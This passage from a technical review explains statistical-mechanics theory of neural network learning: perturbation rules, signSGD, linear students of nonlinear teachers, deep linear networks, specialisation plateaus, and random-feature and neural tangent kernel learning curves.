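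This theory captures only part of what happens with language models. A strong language model already knows a lot from pretraining, and a weak supervisor's labels may mainly indicate which of the model's abilities to use. Oliveira and Paquette's student starts from zero, and its only advantage is its width. The best stopping time also depends on the complexity of the target. In the random-feature model, a wide range of stopping times works if the teacher can express the whole target, but a supervisor without correct labels would have no direct way to check this condition.

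## Training without the exact gradient: node and weight perturbation

In all the models so far, the student calculates from each label how every weight should change. Perturbation rules need only the size of the error. They make a small random change, measure whether the error rises or falls, and adjust the weights accordingly. Werfel and colleagues used the linear teacher-student model in 2003 to calculate how much slower such rules are than SGD, and extended the work in 2005.

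A learner can lack the gradient for several reasons. Analog chips have manufacturing flaws, so the real circuit differs from the one whose gradient an engineer would calculate. In reinforcement learning, the learner may receive only a single reward, with no formula connecting it to the weights. Brains probably can't compute the gradient by backpropagation, the standard method for multilayer networks, because synapses would have to carry signals in both directions and neurons would have to treat forward and backward signals differently.

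### Two ways to estimate the gradient

The networks now have N inputs and M outputs, so the student has MN weights. The error E on one example is half the sum of the squared errors of all the outputs. Node perturbation works as follows:

1. Measure E for the current input.
2. Add an independent Gaussian random number ξ_i with variance s² to each output, and measure the new error E′.
3. Change the weight from input j to output i by −(η/√N)(E′ − E)ξ_i x_j/s².

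Weight perturbation instead adds a random number ψ_ij with variance s² to every weight and changes that weight by −η(E′ − E)ψ_ij/s². Both rules move the student in the direction of the noise if the noise lowered the error, and in the opposite direction if it raised the error.

In the four-component example, with a blank student, a label of 1 and s = 0.1, the error before the perturbation is 0.5. If node perturbation raises the output by 0.1, the error falls to 0.405, and the weights change as if the label exceeded the output by 0.95. If it lowers the output by 0.1, the error rises to 0.605, and the weights change as if the difference were 1.05. These two values average to 1, the true difference between the label and the output.

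Now suppose weight perturbation adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to the weights. This also lowers the output by 0.1. With η = 0.5, the student's weights become (−0.525, 0.525, −0.525, −0.525), while SGD would give (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The first weight has moved the wrong way, and all four have moved about twice as far as under SGD.

On average, both rules follow the gradient exactly. If e_i is output i minus its label, node perturbation changes the error by

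E′ − E = Σ e_i ξ_i + ½ Σ ξ_i².

Multiplying by ξ_i and averaging over the noise turns the first sum into s²e_i, because the perturbations are independent. The second sum averages to zero, because positive and negative values of ξ_i cancel. The average weight change is therefore −(η/√N)e_i x_j, which is the SGD update. The same calculation works for weight perturbation.

### How much slower the perturbation rules are

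With noiseless labels and γ = η/N, each update multiplies the mean error by

- 1 − 2γ + (N + 2)γ² for SGD,
- 1 − 2γ + (M + 2)(N + 2)γ² for node perturbation,
- 1 − 2γ + (MN + 2)(N + 2)γ² for weight perturbation.

Both perturbation rules also add a small constant, which produces a residual error discussed below. The term −2γ is the same for all three rules because their average updates are the same. The rules otherwise differ only in the γ² term, which is the error added by random movement. If c is the coefficient of γ², training converges for γ below 2/c and is fastest at γ = 1/c, where each update removes a fraction 1/c of the error.

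The simulations that confirmed the SGD factor, with N = 20 and M = 25, also agreed with the other two formulas. If we ignore the residual error, the formulas give the following values for these sizes.

| Rule | Limit on γ | Best γ | Examples needed to cut the error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.091 | 0.045 | 99 |
| Node perturbation | 0.0034 | 0.0017 | 2,730 |
| Weight perturbation | 0.00018 | 0.000091 | 50,900 |

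Node perturbation is about 28 times slower than SGD, and weight perturbation is about 19 times slower than node perturbation. For large networks, these factors approach M and N. They reflect how many dimensions each rule searches. Weight perturbation tries a random direction in a space of MN = 500 dimensions, and only one direction is the gradient for the current example. Node perturbation searches only the 25 dimensions of the outputs. It then multiplies by the inputs x_j, which gives the correct weight changes because each output is a weighted sum.

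Node perturbation can therefore work well in a very large network if there are few outputs. With one output, Gaussian noise makes it three times slower than SGD. If each perturbation is instead +s or −s with equal probability, the factor M + 2 becomes M, and node perturbation with one output is as fast as SGD.

### The residual error

A perturbation rule changes the weights even when the student is perfect. Any perturbation of a correct output increases the error, so the rule moves the weights in the direction opposite to the perturbation. In the four-component example, raising a correct output by 0.1 increases E by 0.005, and the weights change as if the output had been 0.05 too high.

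These movements leave a residual error even when the labels have no noise. At the best step sizes, this error is about s²M²/8 for both rules. With s = 0.001, N = 20 and M = 25, the error is less than 0.0001, compared with 12.5 for a blank student. It vanishes as s approaches zero, but a smaller s also makes the change in E harder to measure.

In a brain or a chip, the first measurement of the error would be noisy too. Hara, Katahira and Okada (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Node-perturbation Learning with Noisy Baseline*, derived equations for R and Q with this added noise and confirmed the resulting error curves in simulations with N = 1,000. The extra noise can help because each perturbation raises the error by ½Σξ_i² regardless of its direction, and these increases cancel on average when the noise is equally strong in both measurements. For M = 25, equally strong noise reduces the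 residual error about 14-fold at the best learning rate, although learning takes nearly twice as long.

### Why the curves coincide at small step sizes

If γ is small enough, the γ² terms are negligible and the error after n examples is proportional to (1 − 2γ)^n under all three rules. Individual updates still differ greatly between the rules, but the components perpendicular to the gradient affect the error only to second order in γ.

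The perturbation rules are still inefficient at small step sizes. They match SGD there because SGD is also learning far more slowly than it could. For N = 20 and M = 25, with a step size of 0.00001, cutting the error to 1% takes about 230,000 examples with SGD, 231,000 with node perturbation and 244,000 with weight perturbation. With a larger step size, SGD could do it with 99 examples, more than 2,000 times fewer.

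Werfel and colleagues repeated the comparison on a nonlinear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs. Its units applied the hyperbolic tangent to their weighted sums, and a teacher with random weights supplied the labels. At a step size of 0.0004, the three curves coincided. At 0.004, weight perturbation failed to reach a low error, and at 0.04 node perturbation failed as well. The linear formulas predict this order of failure, but single runs at three step sizes are too little data to test the factors of M and N.

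### The square-root claim

Before this work, the accepted estimate for weight perturbation was more optimistic. Cauwenberghs, in *A Fast Stochastic Error-Descent Algorithm for Supervised Learning and Optimization*, argued that perturbing all P parameters at once makes learning only √P times slower than gradient descent, while perturbing them one at a time makes it P times slower. He reasoned that training becomes unstable when updates exceed a certain length. At the same learning rate, a perturbation update is about √P times as long as an exact gradient update, so the learning rate has to be √P times smaller.

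Werfel and colleagues accept the estimate of the length but ask whether such an update reduces the error. A random update has the same second-order effect, an increase in error, as an exact update of the same length, but only about 1/√P of its length points along the gradient. For the first-order decrease in error to exceed this increase, the learning rate has to fall by another factor of √P, or P in total. With 500 weights, the square-root rule would allow a step size of 0.0041 in the example above, but at that step size the mean error under weight perturbation grows by 17% with every training example.

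Perturbing all the weights at once is therefore faster than perturbing one at a time, but by much less than Cauwenberghs thought. In their 2005 version, Werfel and colleagues found that the speedup does not depend on the size of the network.

### When weight perturbation catches up

The extra factor of N depends on the student receiving a new random input for every update. The error on each input depends on the weights along only one of N directions. Weight perturbation also changes the weights along the other N − 1 directions, about which the current error gives no information, and this makes the student's outputs for other inputs less accurate. Node perturbation does not, because its updates are multiples of the input.

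Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022), in *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, studied the opposite case, in which a linear network is trained repeatedly on one fixed sequence of inputs, as a songbird practises its song. The network receives one error score after each attempt. If the sequence has T time steps and its inputs span D dimensions, both rules learn at the same speed, which depends on MD. The final error is proportional to D for weight perturbation and to T for node perturbation, and D is at most T. Node perturbation must add new noise at every time step, and much of this noise changes the outputs in ways that no choice of weights could reproduce.

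Larger batches help weight perturbation for a similar reason, because each perturbation is tested on more directions. Züge and colleagues find that weight perturbation's progress per update grows in proportion to the batch size, while node perturbation's does not change.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, weight perturbation can come close to the accuracy of backpropagation, but it needs large batches and many more passes through the data. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) reports results from a 2023 thesis for a network with 100 hidden units. After about 50,000 updates, weight perturbation reached an accuracy of about 63% with single examples and 92–93% with batches of 1,000. With batches of 10,000, it reached 97% after about 450,000 updates, or 75,000 passes through the data. Backpropagation achieved 97.5–98% early in training.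 After ten passes, weight perturbation had reached 90.2% and backpropagation 97.4%.

Node perturbation also causes weights to grow in networks with a hidden layer. Hiratani, Mehta and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials for On the Stability and Scalability of Node Perturbation Learning*, derive order-parameter equations for a linear network with one wide hidden layer. The noise makes the squared length of the input weights grow at a rate proportional to the number of hidden units, which does not happen under SGD. With noisy labels, the equations imply that this growth continues even when the student matches the teacher, whereas in the single-layer model the weights only fluctuate around the teacher's.

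### Keeping only the sign of the gradient

Theorists can use the same linear model to test rules that discard part of the gradient. SignSGD changes every weight by the same amount, η/√N, and uses the gradient only to decide whether to raise or lower each weight. Theorists study it as a simplified version of Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and is widely used to train language models.

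Xiao, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Risk Curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions*, derive its error curve for large N. For a single output, inputs of equal variance and Gaussian label noise, their equation is

dε/dt = −(4η/π) ε/√(2ε + σ²) + η²/2.

The last term is constant because the steps do not shrink as the student improves. At a constant learning rate, signSGD therefore has a noise floor of π²η²/32 even with perfect labels. For inputs with a power-law spectrum, *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* finds a similar term that does not fade during training.

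With Gaussian noise and the best learning rate at every moment, signSGD follows the same curve as optimally scheduled SGD but needs π²/4, or about 2.5, times as many examples because it discards the size of the error.

For other kinds of noise, the comparison can change greatly. Suppose that the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for 90% of labels and 3 for the other 10%. The equations of Xiao and colleagues imply that, late in training, signSGD learns about 30 times as fast as SGD when each uses its best schedule. A badly wrong label causes a very large SGD update but moves a signSGD student no further than any other label. If the noise is always +0.3 or −0.3, signSGD almost stops learning once the student's errors are well below 0.3, because the sign of the total error then depends only on the noise. Larger batches reduce this problem.

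SignSGD also reduces the differences in learning speed between strong and weak inputs. If the input components are uncorrelated, it learns each one at a rate proportional to its standard deviation instead of its variance. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1, the strong components are learned about 4.4 times as fast as the weak ones, compared with 19 times under SGD. The benefit disappears if a random rotation mixes the components, because every coordinate then has nearly the same variance. Xiao and colleagues conjecture that Adam rescales the inputs in the same way.

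Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, compare the two methods on power-law spectra with noisy labels, assuming uncorrelated components and a continuous approximation to training. As before, let the input variances fall as k^(−a) and each direction's share of the initial error as k^(−b). With the best schedules, signSGD needs less data than SGD only if b is smaller than a, that is, if the teacher's weights are larger in directions with less input variance. For a = 3 and b = 2, using 1,000 times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 32 with signSGD and 10 with SGD.

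If b equals a, both rules use data equally well, but only signSGD's batch size can grow with the number of examples without increasing the error by more than a constant factor. It can grow as the square root of that number. In language-model training, Wang and colleagues found that their signSGD formula described the effect of batch size on sign-based methods better than the corresponding SGD formula.

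## What a single linear layer cannot show

A linear student trained on a nonlinear teacher's labels learns the best linear approximation to the teacher. It can never remove the remaining error, which disturbs its training as label noise does. Hidden units, depth and nonlinear activation functions each change how learning proceeds, sometimes without expanding the set of functions the student can represent.

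### A linear student of a nonlinear teacher

Let the noiseless label be g(ρ), where ρ = w*·x/√N is the teacher's local field and g is any function, such as the sign. For Gaussian inputs, ρ is a standard Gaussian. Define

κ = ⟨ρ g(ρ)⟩

and split the label into a linear part and a remainder, g(ρ) = κρ + r. This choice of κ makes the remainder uncorrelated with ρ, because ⟨ρr⟩ = κ − κ⟨ρ²⟩ = 0. The remainder is also uncorrelated with the student's output λ. The two fields are jointly Gaussian, so λ equals Rρ plus a part that has mean zero and is independent of ρ, and neither term correlates with r.

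Write σ_r² for ⟨r²⟩, which equals ⟨g²⟩ − κ². The same averages as before now give

dR/dt = η(κ − R),

dQ/dt = 2η(κR − Q) + η²(κ² − 2κR + Q + σ_r² + σ²).

These are exactly the equations for a linear teacher with weights κw* and label noise of variance σ_r² + σ². The generalisation error has two parts,

ε = ½(κ² − 2κR + Q) + ½σ_r².

The first part decays to the usual noise floor. The second does not depend on the student's weights, so no amount of training reduces it. The final error is

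ε∞ = σ_r²/2 + η(σ_r² + σ²)/(4 − 2η).

If the teacher outputs only the sign of ρ, κ is the average of |ρ|, which is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The labels have variance 1, so σ_r² = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, and the lowest possible error is about 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a student with zero weights. A constant learning rate raises the final error above this minimum, even when every label is correct. The final error is 0.19 at η = 0.1 and 0.36 at η = 1, and above η ≈ 1.27 it is higher than the error of a student with zero weights.

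The squared error understates how much the student learns, because the student's weights do approach the teacher's direction. The trained student's output has the wrong sign for only 5.5% of inputs at η = 0.1, and for 21% at η = 1.

How much a linear student can learn varies greatly with g:

| Teacher's output | κ | Blank student's error | Lowest error of a linear student |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign of ρ | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
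| erf(ρ/√2), an S-shaped curve | 0.56 | 0.167 | 0.0075 |
| max(0, ρ), known as ReLU | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| ρ² − 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the ReLU teacher, adding a trainable constant to the student's output would lower the last figure to 0.045. No similar change helps with the teacher ρ² − 1, because its labels have no linear correlation with the inputs. A linear student trained on those labels at any constant learning rate only accumulates noise.

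The equivalence also holds for some methods that fit a fixed set of examples. *LASSO with Non-linear Measurements is Equivalent to One With Linear Measurements* (Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2015) proves it for the lasso, a form of linear regression that favours solutions with few nonzero weights. Its coefficient and noise variance are the κ and σ_r² above. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) splits the labels in the same way and finds that the remainders of different examples are independent, as label noise would be. It also describes the linear part and the remainder as statistically independent, as does *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features* (2022). This is too strong for a sign teacher, whose linear part and remainder are both functions of ρ, but the calculation only requires them to be uncorrelated.

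A student can therefore overfit labels that contain no mistakes. With a sign teacher and 1.1 examples per weight, the earlier formula for a fully trained student gives an error of σ_r²/(2(α − 1)) ≈ 1.8 on top of the unavoidable 0.18. The error peaks at α = 1 because the student is too simple to match the teacher.

### Redundant linear units

Suppose the teacher is linear again and the student has K linear hidden units, with weights w_k and outgoing weights v_k. The student's output is the same as that of a single linear unit with weights u = Σ v_k w_k. If the outgoing weights are fixed, an update adds (η/√N)v_k δx to each w_k, which changes u by (η/√N)(Σ v_k²)δx. The student therefore behaves like a single-unit student with learning rate η Σ v_k².

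If every outgoing weight is 1, the effective learning rate is Kη, which gives the noise floor from Goldt and colleagues mentioned earlier, ηKσ²/(4 − 2ηK). At η = 0.05, the floor rises from 0.013σ² with one unit to 0.17σ² with ten, and training no longer converges with 40. A student with one linear unit is therefore best for a linear teacher of any size.

When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of a linear student, the final error no longer depended on K. If both layers have the same small η, training keeps the difference between v_k² and w_k·w_k/N constant for each unit, so the two quantities stay nearly equal when all weights start close to zero. To match a teacher of length √N, the student then needs Σ v_k² = 1 for any K, which makes the effective learning rate independent of K as well.

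The following table compares the arrangements for ten units and η = 0.05.

| Outgoing weights | Effective learning rate | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| fixed at 1 | 0.5 | 0.17σ² |
| trained from small values | 0.05 | 0.013σ² |
| fixed at 1/10 | 0.005 | 0.0013σ² |

All three students can represent the same functions, yet their error floors differ by a factor of more than 100. The student with outgoing weights of 1/10 has the lowest floor, but it learns about 75 times more slowly than the one with weights of 1. Goldt and colleagues also checked that the slower student's final weights would be a fixed point if both layers were trained, but SGD never reached that point from small random weights.

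### Depth and S-shaped learning

Training both layers also changes the shape of the learning curve. The weights of the two layers multiply each other, so the equations of motion are nonlinear even though the output is still linear in x. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves these equations for networks with several outputs. It assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and small steps on the whole training set, so the theory has no SGD noise.

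A singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly they are correlated. If the first layer carries a mode with strength a and the second with strength b, the network as a whole carries it with strength u = ab. With T for training time multiplied by the learning rate,

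da/dT = b(s − ab),

db/dT = a(s − ab).

Each layer learns at a speed proportional to the other layer's strength, so a mode that is almost absent from both layers grows very slowly. The difference a² − b² stays constant throughout. For a = b, which is nearly true after a start from small weights, the two equations combine into

du/dT = 2u(s − u),

and the solution for a starting strength u₀ is an S-shaped curve,

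u(T) = s e^(2sT)/(e^(2sT) − 1 + s/u₀).

In a single layer, the corresponding equation is du/dT = s − u, so learning is fastest at the start and every mode completes the same fraction of its growth in the same time. The table shows how much of each of two modes a network has learned, starting from zero with one layer and from u₀ = 10⁻⁶ with two layers.

| T | One layer, either mode | Two layers, s = 1 | Two layers, s = 0.25 |
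|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 99% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 55% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.8% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The two-layer network learns one mode at a time. It has learned half of a mode by time ln(s/u₀)/(2s), roughly, where s is the mode's strength and u₀ is its initial value, set by the starting weights. The network therefore learns stronger modes first. The starting weights matter much more than in a single layer. Raising u₀ from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01 shortens this time for the strong mode from 6.9 to 2.3.

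Saxe and colleagues tested the solution on 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. The solution assumes that the modes start separated in the hidden layer, but it also fitted linear networks that started from small random weights. It also reasonably approximated a network with hyperbolic tangent units, though they expected this agreement to depend on the task. Saxe's *Précis of Deep linear neural networks* applies the theory to child development, in which children learn broad distinctions between categories before finer ones.

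With fewer hidden units than modes, the network eventually keeps only the strongest modes. Its error has no poor local minima, but it does have saddle points, where the surface is flat but some directions lead down. Training can stall near these points, and more layers can make the stall much longer. From small random weights, the number of iterations grows exponentially with depth, while suitable orthogonal starting weights keep the delay finite at any depth. *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (2026) uses linear teachers to study the first steps of two- and three-layer linear students that start from Gaussian weights.

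A teacher with a single output has only one mode, but a diagonal linear network can still learn the teacher's weights one at a time. Each effective weight in this network is a product a_i b_i that multiplies a single input component. With small steps and inputs of equal variance, every positive weight follows the S-shaped curve, with the teacher's weight w*_i in place of s. Large weights rise early while small ones stay near zero for a long time, which fits the tendency of these networks to find solutions with few nonzero weights.

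R and Q cannot describe this process, because how fast each weight changes depends on its current size. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* derives a deterministic partial differential equation, with integral terms, that gives the error and the curvature. For large N, single runs stay close to its predictions at learning rates of order one. They stay close even at rates high enough that training diverges, where earlier approximations for small steps are not guaranteed to hold.

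### Plateaus and specialisation

A student with nonlinear hidden units can learn more than linear functions, but its units must first take on different roles. Saad and Solla studied a teacher and a student with three hidden units each. Each unit applies g(z) = erf(z/√2) to the weighted sum of its inputs, and the network adds the results. The teacher's three weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The order parameters are now nine overlaps between student and teacher units and six among the student's units.

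At η = 0.1, the error falls quickly to about 0.02, stays there for a long time, and then falls to zero. On this plateau, all three student units point along the sum of the teacher's three weight vectors, with an overlap of about 0.26 with each. That sum is also the only direction a linear student could learn from this teacher. By the formula above, the lowest error a linear student can reach is ½(1 − 3/π) = 0.0225. Saad and Solla calculate 0.0203 for the plateau at small η. This is 96% below the blank student's error of 0.5, but only 10% below the best linear student's error.

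The plateau comes from the symmetry between hidden units described earlier. Identical units receive identical updates, so they stay identical. Near the plateau, the weights are the best possible for units that remain alike. Further progress requires the units to specialise, each aligning with a different teacher unit.

Specialisation starts from small random differences. A unit that is slightly closer to one teacher unit than to the others moves further towards it, and its overlaps with the others shrink. At first, the resulting gains and losses in error cancel to first order, so specialisation does not show in the learning curve. Saad and Solla find that the differences grow by a factor of e every 22/η units of t for K = 3, and every 2πK/η units for large K. For K = 3 and η = 0.1, this takes about 217 units. Starting with differences ten times smaller therefore prolongs the plateau by about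 500N examples, or half a million for N = 1,000.

Sources differ on what causes the escape. Saad and Solla obtained their growth rate after dropping the terms proportional to η², so the instability is already present in gradient flow, at least for this network. Goldt and colleagues, in their first 2019 paper, instead attribute specialisation to those terms.

The plateau also changes when the learning rate should fall. For a linear student with noisy labels, the best schedule lowers η from the first example. Saad and Solla studied students with fewer units than the teacher. They kept η constant until specialisation had begun and then reduced it, because the length of the plateau is inversely proportional to η.

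Their equations are explicit because the averages over local fields have closed forms when the activation is the erf function. Modern networks more often use ReLU units. Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025) derive order-parameter equations for a particular case of ReLU networks, at any learning rate, in *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*.

### When extra units help

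A student with more hidden units than its teacher has units left over after specialisation. If all outgoing weights are fixed at 1, the surplus units should shrink to zero, but label noise keeps moving them. For M teacher units and L surplus student units, Goldt and colleagues find a noise floor of

ε∞ ≈ (ησ²/2π)(L + M/√3)

at small η. Each surplus unit contributes about 1.7 times as much error as a useful one. Weight decay did not help in any of their experiments, and replacing the Gaussian inputs with images of handwritten digits left the result unchanged.

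Training both layers reverses the effect of size for these S-shaped units. In one run, a student with five units learned from a teacher with two. Two student units aligned with one teacher unit and three with the other, and the outgoing weights in each group added up to roughly the teacher's outgoing weight. The student thus averaged several noisy estimates of each teacher unit. For a teacher with one unit and an outgoing weight of 1, the floor at small η is

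ε∞ ≈ ησ²/(2√3πK).

Going from one student unit to ten therefore lowers the floor tenfold, whereas with outgoing weights fixed at 1 it would rise about 17-fold.

The effective learning rate again explains the difference. An S-shaped unit reproduces the teacher's curve only if its weight vector has the right length, so a group of K units must split the outgoing weight. If they split it equally, each gets 1/K and Σ v_k² = 1/K. A linear unit's weight vector can have any length because its outgoing weight can compensate, and training from small starting weights leads to Σ v_k² = 1. In the experiments, ReLU students resembled linear ones in that their final error stayed the same as K grew.

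Even students with S-shaped units do not always reach the averaging solution. Large students can stay for a long time on a plateau where their units are unevenly divided among the teacher's. The error there is only slightly above the best value, so there is little to move them off the plateau.

The best number of student units can also depend on the size of the training set. Goldt and colleagues repeatedly trained students with fixed outgoing weights on finite training sets, using a teacher with four units and 784 inputs. Among students with S-shaped activation functions, those with four units did best when there were 50 examples per input component. With four examples per component, students with more units than the teacher did better. For linear students, one unit was best in both cases.

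### Wider and more structured students

The number of overlaps grows roughly as the square of the number of hidden units, so the equations of Saad and Solla become unmanageable for wide networks. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies students and teachers whose width grows in proportion to N, and tracks the distribution of the overlaps instead of each overlap individually.

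Their method extends the split into κρ and a remainder. It expands the activation function in Hermite polynomials, which are mutually uncorrelated for a standard Gaussian input. The degree-one coefficient is κ, and the higher ones describe the quadratic, cubic and later parts of the remainder. At a given learning rate, learning then proceeds in stages:

- After a number of updates of order N, the student has learned the linear part of the teacher.
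- After order N² updates, it has learned the quadratic part. Activation functions like erf or the hyperbolic tangent have no such part and skip this stage.
- Individual units then specialise, driven by the lowest remaining degree r, which is at least 3. This takes of order N^(1+r/2) updates, apart from logarithmic factors.

During the first two stages, the overlaps follow a Gaussian distribution, so a few averages describe the whole process. The parts the student has not yet learned act as noise, just as r did for the linear student. Once units specialise, some overlaps become much larger than the rest and this description fails. Zhou and colleagues can predict when that happens, but they have no small set of equations for what follows.

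Simulations with up to 560 inputs and 560 hidden units at η = 0.1 matched the predicted timing, although a cautious estimate of SGD noise had suggested that η must shrink as the network grows, which would raise the time to order N^r. The proposed explanation is that after the quadratic stage, the student already matches the teacher's weights up to a rotation among the hidden units, which filters out part of the gradient noise.

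If the activation function is purely quadratic, nothing removes that rotation. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau et al., 2026) studies a student whose output is the average of its squared local fields. This student cannot start from zero weights, because its updates are proportional to its local fields and would stay at zero. It first adjusts the lengths of its weight vectors, then stays on a plateau while tiny overlaps with the teacher grow exponentially.

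Extra student units barely shorten this wait. With a learning rate proportional to the student's width, the growth rate depends only on the number of teacher units. For three teacher units and N = 10,000, the formula of Bocchi and colleagues implies that a student with 30 units takes only about 7% less time than one with three to reduce its error by 10%.

The quadratic student eventually reaches zero error at one of a continuous family of solutions that all give the same output. Bocchi and colleagues prove that, at small learning rates, it ends at the solution closest to its starting weights. The student's individual units need not match the teacher's, so someone who looked for matching units could wrongly conclude that it had failed to learn.

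Order parameters can also isolate the effect of an architecture. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, the teacher applies the same filter at each of P positions in the input. A convolutional student also shares one filter across positions, while a locally connected student trains a separate filter for each. If the positions are uncorrelated and the two students start from matching weights, the locally connected student follows exactly the same learning curve as the convolutional one, but needs P times as many examples to reach each point on it.

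With D features at each position, a convolutional student needs a number of examples proportional to D if its filter is as wide as the teacher's, and proportional to D log D if its filter is wider. The wider filter requires more examples because the student first approaches a saddle point that is symmetric under reflection of the filter. It escapes as random initial differences of size 1/√D grow, which takes time proportional to log D.

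Correlations between positions, which are common in images, weaken the case for weight sharing. With such correlations, noisy labels, and the same small learning rate for both students, the convolutional student has a higher final error than the locally connected one. When each student uses the best learning rate for the planned length of training, the locally connected student is better in short runs and the convolutional student is better in long ones.

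### What a single layer rules out

Feature learning means that training changes the quantities from which a network computes its output. A single linear layer computes its output directly from the inputs, and training changes only the weight on each input, so the layer has no features to learn. It also has no interchangeable units, so specialisation cannot occur.

For a related reason, the error of a linear student cannot plateau and then drop suddenly. With noiseless labels, fresh examples and a small constant learning rate, the error is a sum of decaying exponentials with positive coefficients, so it falls ever more slowly. Unequal input variances can produce a long, nearly flat tail, but no sudden drop after it. A learning curve that shows such a drop under these conditions is evidence of something the single-layer model lacks.

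When a single linear layer learns online, its starting weights have only a temporary effect because their contribution to the error decays exponentially. They affect the final result only if training doesn't change the weights along some directions, as happens when there are fewer distinct examples than weights. In the quadratic network, the starting weights determine which solution the student reaches even with unlimited examples.

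## When nonlinear networks follow the linear theory

The equations for a linear student apply to any network whose output is linear in the weights that training changes. The output does not have to be linear in the inputs. A network meets this condition exactly if SGD trains only its last layer, and approximately if the network is so wide that its weights barely move. In both cases, training adjusts a weighted sum

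w·ψ(x),

where ψ(x) is a fixed list of numbers, called features, that the network computes from the input. The features take the place of the inputs, and the variances along their principal directions take the place of the input spectrum. The two-layer linear network of the previous section is the opposite case, linear in its inputs but not in its weights.

### Random features and the neural tangent kernel

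Random-feature models keep a hidden layer's random weights fixed and train only the output weights. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, this training is ordinary least squares on the outputs of the hidden units.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) extends the idea to networks that train all their layers. Close to the initial weights θ₀, the output is approximately

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ψ(x)·(θ − θ₀),

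where ψ(x) now lists the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight, taken at θ₀. The kernel is the dot product Θ(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′). It gives the effect of training on one input on the output for another: if the student's output for x′ is too low by δ, one step of size γ raises its output for x by γδΘ(x, x′). For a single linear layer, Θ is simply x·x′/N.

Wide networks can stay close to this approximation because many small changes add up. Suppose a network sums the outputs of K hidden units and divides by √K. To change the total by an amount of order 1, training has to change each unit by only about 1/√K. The terms the approximation leaves out are then about 1/√K of the change in the output, or roughly 10% for 100 units and 1% for 10,000. But if the network divides by K instead, each unit has to change by an amount of order 1, and the approximation fails at any width.

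### Predicting learning curves on images

Bordelon and Pehlevan, whose equations for unequal variances appeared earlier, developed them mainly for such fixed features. They split the labels into a part that the features can express and a remainder,

y(x) = w*·ψ(x) + y⊥(x),

with the remainder uncorrelated with the features. As with the nonlinear teacher in the previous section, the remainder acts as label noise.

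This split provides a teacher for photographs, which don't come with one. The theorist treats the dataset as the distribution of inputs and finds the weights w* that best reproduce its labels. She can then calculate the variance of each feature direction and the teacher's weight along it before training starts. These numbers, the step size and the batch size determine the predicted curve, so nothing has to be fitted to the observed curve.

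The prediction assumes that the features are Gaussian. If they aren't, the mean error also depends on the fourth moments, which are averages of products of four features. Bordelon and Pehlevan give an exact formula for this case, but it includes a value for every pair of directions, so with 4,000 features it involves a matrix with about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ entries.

The upper bound mentioned earlier is simpler to use. Let p and q be any two weighted sums of the features, and suppose that some constant c satisfies

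⟨p²q²⟩ ≤ c⟨p²⟩⟨q²⟩ + (c + 1)⟨pq⟩².

Gaussian features satisfy this condition with equality at c = 1. For other features, the error is at most what the Gaussian formula gives for a batch c times smaller. The earlier example of inputs with varying contrast satisfies it with c = 1.375. For a large student trained on single examples, the bound then guarantees convergence up to a learning rate of about 1.45, while the true limit is 1.6.

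Bordelon and Pehlevan first tested the theory on real data by training a student with 4,000 random ReLU features to tell eights from nines in the MNIST digits. If the features had equal variance, the error would have fallen exponentially, by a factor of e for roughly every 4,000 examples. The measured error instead followed a power law late in training, as the theory predicts for the features' actual, unequal variances. They found the Gaussian formula accurate here and for wide networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The fourth moments of a random-feature model differed from their Gaussian values by only about 5%.

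In a second test, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained every layer of networks with 500 units per layer. They used the infinite-width kernel to estimate how fast the feature variances and the teacher's signal fall from one direction to the next. These two rates determine the exponent of the learning curve, as in the section on unequal variances. The predicted exponents matched the measured curves for fully connected networks of several depths on MNIST. Deeper networks learned faster because their feature variances fell more slowly. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network had a better exponent than a fully connected one because less of the teacher's signal lay in low-variance directions.

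The second test is less demanding because an exponent describes only the slope of a curve. Still, 500 units is far from infinite width, and Bordelon and Pehlevan used a kernel that contains no information from training.

The theory can also be adapted to repeated training on a fixed set of images. The covariance of the training images governs how the weights change, and the covariance of the test distribution determines how much test error the remaining weight errors produce. For random features on MNIST, the predictions matched the measured training and test errors. The training error went to zero, while the test error levelled off at a value that depended on the number of training images.

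### Batch size at a fixed computing budget

A larger batch always lowers the expected error after a given number of updates, but each update uses more examples. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore fixed the total number of examples (the number of updates times the batch size) and asked which batch size gives the lowest error.

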